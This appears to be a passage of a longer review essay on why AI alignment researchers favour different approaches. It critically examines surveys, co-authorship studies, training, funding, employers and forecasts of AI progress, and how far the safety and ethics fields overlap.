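In 2024 about 125 alignment researchers answered a survey by AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents were most hopeful about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can and will do. They ranked methods for training and editing models next. They were less excited about getting AI systems to solve alignment, and least excited about theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility.

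The theory-first view was therefore unpopular even among specialists. But they generally doubted that existing research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, and more than 55% thought the field should be more multidisciplinary.

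AE Studio recruited its respondents by posting on LessWrong and on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Researchers who read neither site had little chance of taking part. The respondents rated technical approaches from an existing list, so they compared interpretability with theory but not with courts or treaties. AE Studio favours what it calls neglected approaches, and it took the results as support for them. The researchers' pessimism about the field gives some reason to try new approaches, but it doesn't show which ones.

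### Two groups that seldom write together

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have long had a reputation for ignoring each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the gap. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these matched keywords from both fields.

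Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Among pairs with one author from each field, 16.9% were linked by a chain of co-authors within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

The gap is probably real, but some of the figures are hard to interpret. About 51% of the authors in the network counted as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both lists. The overall figure of 83.1% is higher than the figures for both safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%), so it must include mixed authors in a different way, perhaps as a third group. If so, many of the collaborations counted as within a group were between people who had worked on both subjects.

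However, an author could easily count as mixed. If every paper independently had a 9.5% chance of matching both lists, someone with ten papers would have a 63% chance of writing at least one that did. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, but this is not very surprising, since a few prolific authors connect almost any network and the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels.

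Jha and colleagues describe Roytburg and Miller's work as a study of citations, but it counts who wrote papers together. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people may learn from researchers they never write with.

The division between safety and ethics also doesn't match the division between physics and diplomacy. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers by the risks they discussed. Participatory methods, which involve the people a system affects, appeared almost only in the ethics papers, as the comparison would suggest. But the safety papers included work on conflicts between AI agents, a problem of diplomacy, and the ethics papers included a good deal of work on defining fairness mathematically.

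Researchers disagree even about what counts as AI safety. A simple definition includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition appealing but at odds with how people in the field talk. If researchers adopted it, much of AI ethics would count as AI safety, and the measured gap would shrink without anyone changing what they did.

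### Training, reading and recruitment

One possible explanation for these differences is education. Casper has remarked that technical people favour technical problems, and legal training probably makes people more likely to think of contracts, which Salib, a legal scholar, has proposed for AI systems. But some people don't fit this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, are computer scientists, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped start the technical research programme.

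Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed experts on their beliefs about AI and their familiarity with the safety literature. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors from a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool humans can control and one that expected it to become an agent humans can't control. Participants who knew the safety literature leaned towards the second view. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than ourselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

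Whether people see AI as a tool or an agent could affect whether they compare alignment to physics or diplomacy. If AI is a tool, the danger comes mainly from its owners, and institutions seem like the solution. If it is an agent with its own aims, somebody needs to understand those aims or bargain with it. But Field did not ask about this comparison, and his clusters may not divide researchers along the same lines.

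Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. His figures fit that explanation, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. People who knew about instrumental convergence, the idea behind Turner and colleagues' theorem, were more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

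One part of the survey tested what causes people's opinions. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short excerpt is also very different from spending four years in a mathematics department. The survey also provides little evidence about safety researchers, since it included at most about ten, most of them from the fellowship that funded it.

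AE Studio also found links with gender and temperament. Men outnumbered women nine to one in its sample. Women were slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of control rather than coexistence, and less likely to think it required a background in a subject such as computer science or physics. People who preferred smaller rewards sooner were slightly more favourable to theory, though one might expect the opposite because such work takes decades. That correlation was 0.19, and AE Studio examined so many relationships that a few this size would probably have appeared by chance.

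Links like these can appear even if nobody's education changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 graduates are evenly split on whether alignment is mainly technical. If 20% of those who think it is join the field and 5% of the others do, the field gains 100 people with the technical view and 25 without it. In a survey, 80% of these researchers would then call the problem mainly technical, even though their work had changed nobody's mind.

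Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how such sorting and persuasion can happen together. They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, follows online debates, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evening. They trace the community's shared outlook to its forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Their account makes it plausible that people adopt a view of the problem while building a career in the field. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety shapes its members more than AI ethics or economics does.

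Opinions that spread this way are also hard to count. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others. That was sensible, because 50 people who trust the same three essays provide much less evidence than 50 who reached the same conclusion separately.

### Employers and funders

An AI company has an obvious reason to prefer technical alignment research, because a better-behaved model is easier to sell, while a regulator might stop the company from selling it at all. The blog post *Problems in AI alignment* points out that nobody talks about "pharmaceutical alignment", although we would also like drug companies to serve people's goals. People accept that buyers, markets and governments do much of the ethical work on drugs outside the laboratory.

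The companies' behaviour doesn't fit this explanation very well, though. Several of the researchers who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt work at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules. Large companies may support rules that they can afford and that would ruin their smaller rivals. But if self-interest can explain both support for regulation and opposition to it, neither is good evidence of self-interest.

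In Field's survey, people in industry were somewhat more likely than academics to say that catastrophic risks were overstated. They averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Industry salaries may have influenced these answers, but people who consider AI dangerous are also less likely to take a job building it.

There is better evidence that funders affect how many people work on a problem. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, funded many AI safety organisations and projects. Ahmed and colleagues say its grants strengthened the community and spread its ideas. Then FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. The community was "still going strong" afterwards, which suggests that its members had not adopted their views just for the money. Comparing what the fund's grantees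 worked on before and after the collapse would be a stronger test, because the money disappeared for reasons unrelated to anyone's views about AI.

Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, propose a way to look for such influences inside organisations. An analyst might count how often a company's documents use the language of profit, of professional standards or of the state, or check whether it buys human ratings from a contractor or consults a community. This could show which interests a decision fits, but not whether the company would have decided differently without them.

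Funders do not all favour one approach. Besides Safeguarded AI, the British government funds the Alignment Project, which its AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with about £15 million. The project invited proposals in subjects from complexity theory to economics. The 2025 Shallow review of technical AI safety, an annual list of research agendas with rough estimates of how many people work on them, includes theory and work on groups of agents alongside the larger fields of interpretability and evaluation. It covers only technical research, so its estimates leave out people who work on treaties or regulation.

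Many of the jobs are outside universities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and collected much of their material from the websites of 35 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and MIRI. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

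Someone with a motive for holding an opinion may still be right. A fire inspector paid to find faulty wiring may be right that the wiring is faulty, and the way to find out is to look at it. But a motive can make the opinion weaker evidence. If a company hired only inspectors who expected to find faults, their unanimous report would be less alarming than the same report from inspectors chosen at random.

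The same caution applies to research about researchers. AE Studio wanted support for neglected approaches and concluded that alignment research needed them. Field, funded by a safety fellowship, suggested that sceptics had read too little about safety. Ahmed and colleagues published in a special issue that Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* describes as critical of the power industrialists have over computer science. Any of them may be right, and each gives readers some way to check, such as AE Studio's public data.

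### How fast people expect AI to advance

Expectations about AI progress explain people's views more directly, because they give people reasons to choose an approach. A sudden jump to superhuman AI would strengthen the case for developing the theory first, while decades of steady progress would leave more time to fix problems and pass new laws.

Field found that the safety researchers in his sample mostly rejected the claim that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about (average agreement was 1.86 out of 5), while academics were divided (3.18). Agreement with this claim also correlated with other beliefs about AI risk, but that may be because people who fear AI for other reasons start to take short forecasts more seriously. Neither Field nor AE Studio reports whether people who expect sudden progress prefer theory. AE Studio did find that most alignment researchers did not expect AGI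 within five years but wrongly thought their colleagues did, so some may have been planning around a consensus that did not exist.

Changes of plan are better evidence of what causes people to choose an approach. MIRI cited a forecast as its reason for putting policy ahead of theory, and Dalrymple cited one as his reason for cancelling the Safeguarded AI competition. People don't always know or disclose their reasons, and MIRI also had disappointing results to consider, but in both cases a belief and a decision changed together.

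They also show that a forecast of AI's abilities doesn't settle which approach to take. Expecting fast progress led MIRI to turn to governments but made one of Leibo and colleagues' readers impatient with talk of norms. The two disagreed about what people could still achieve in the time available.

### How far researchers already mix the approaches

The arguments may make researchers sound more divided than they are. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that the split between ethics and alignment is a caricature that hides a wider range of views. Many people in this debate also use the other side's methods. For example, Nayebi uses theorems to study agreement, and Flint and colleagues use equations, while MIRI's theorists want a treaty.

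Papers on AI safety and AI ethics also show some convergence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the two fields year by year. The fields became more similar mostly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. Both now discuss misleading benchmarks, opaque models and weak governance. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. Comparing papers from before those tools became common would help distinguish a change in subject from a change in style.

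Even when their subjects overlap, researchers may not be working together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term *compartmentalised coexistence* for groups that share a conference or a project but divide the work so neatly that they never have to discuss their disagreements. Funders can produce this too. If the Alignment Project pays a complexity theorist to study verifiers and an economist to study incentives, it has supported both approaches but not necessarily combined them. Combining them would take something like the economist designing a penalty for violations that the theorist has shown an inspector could detect.
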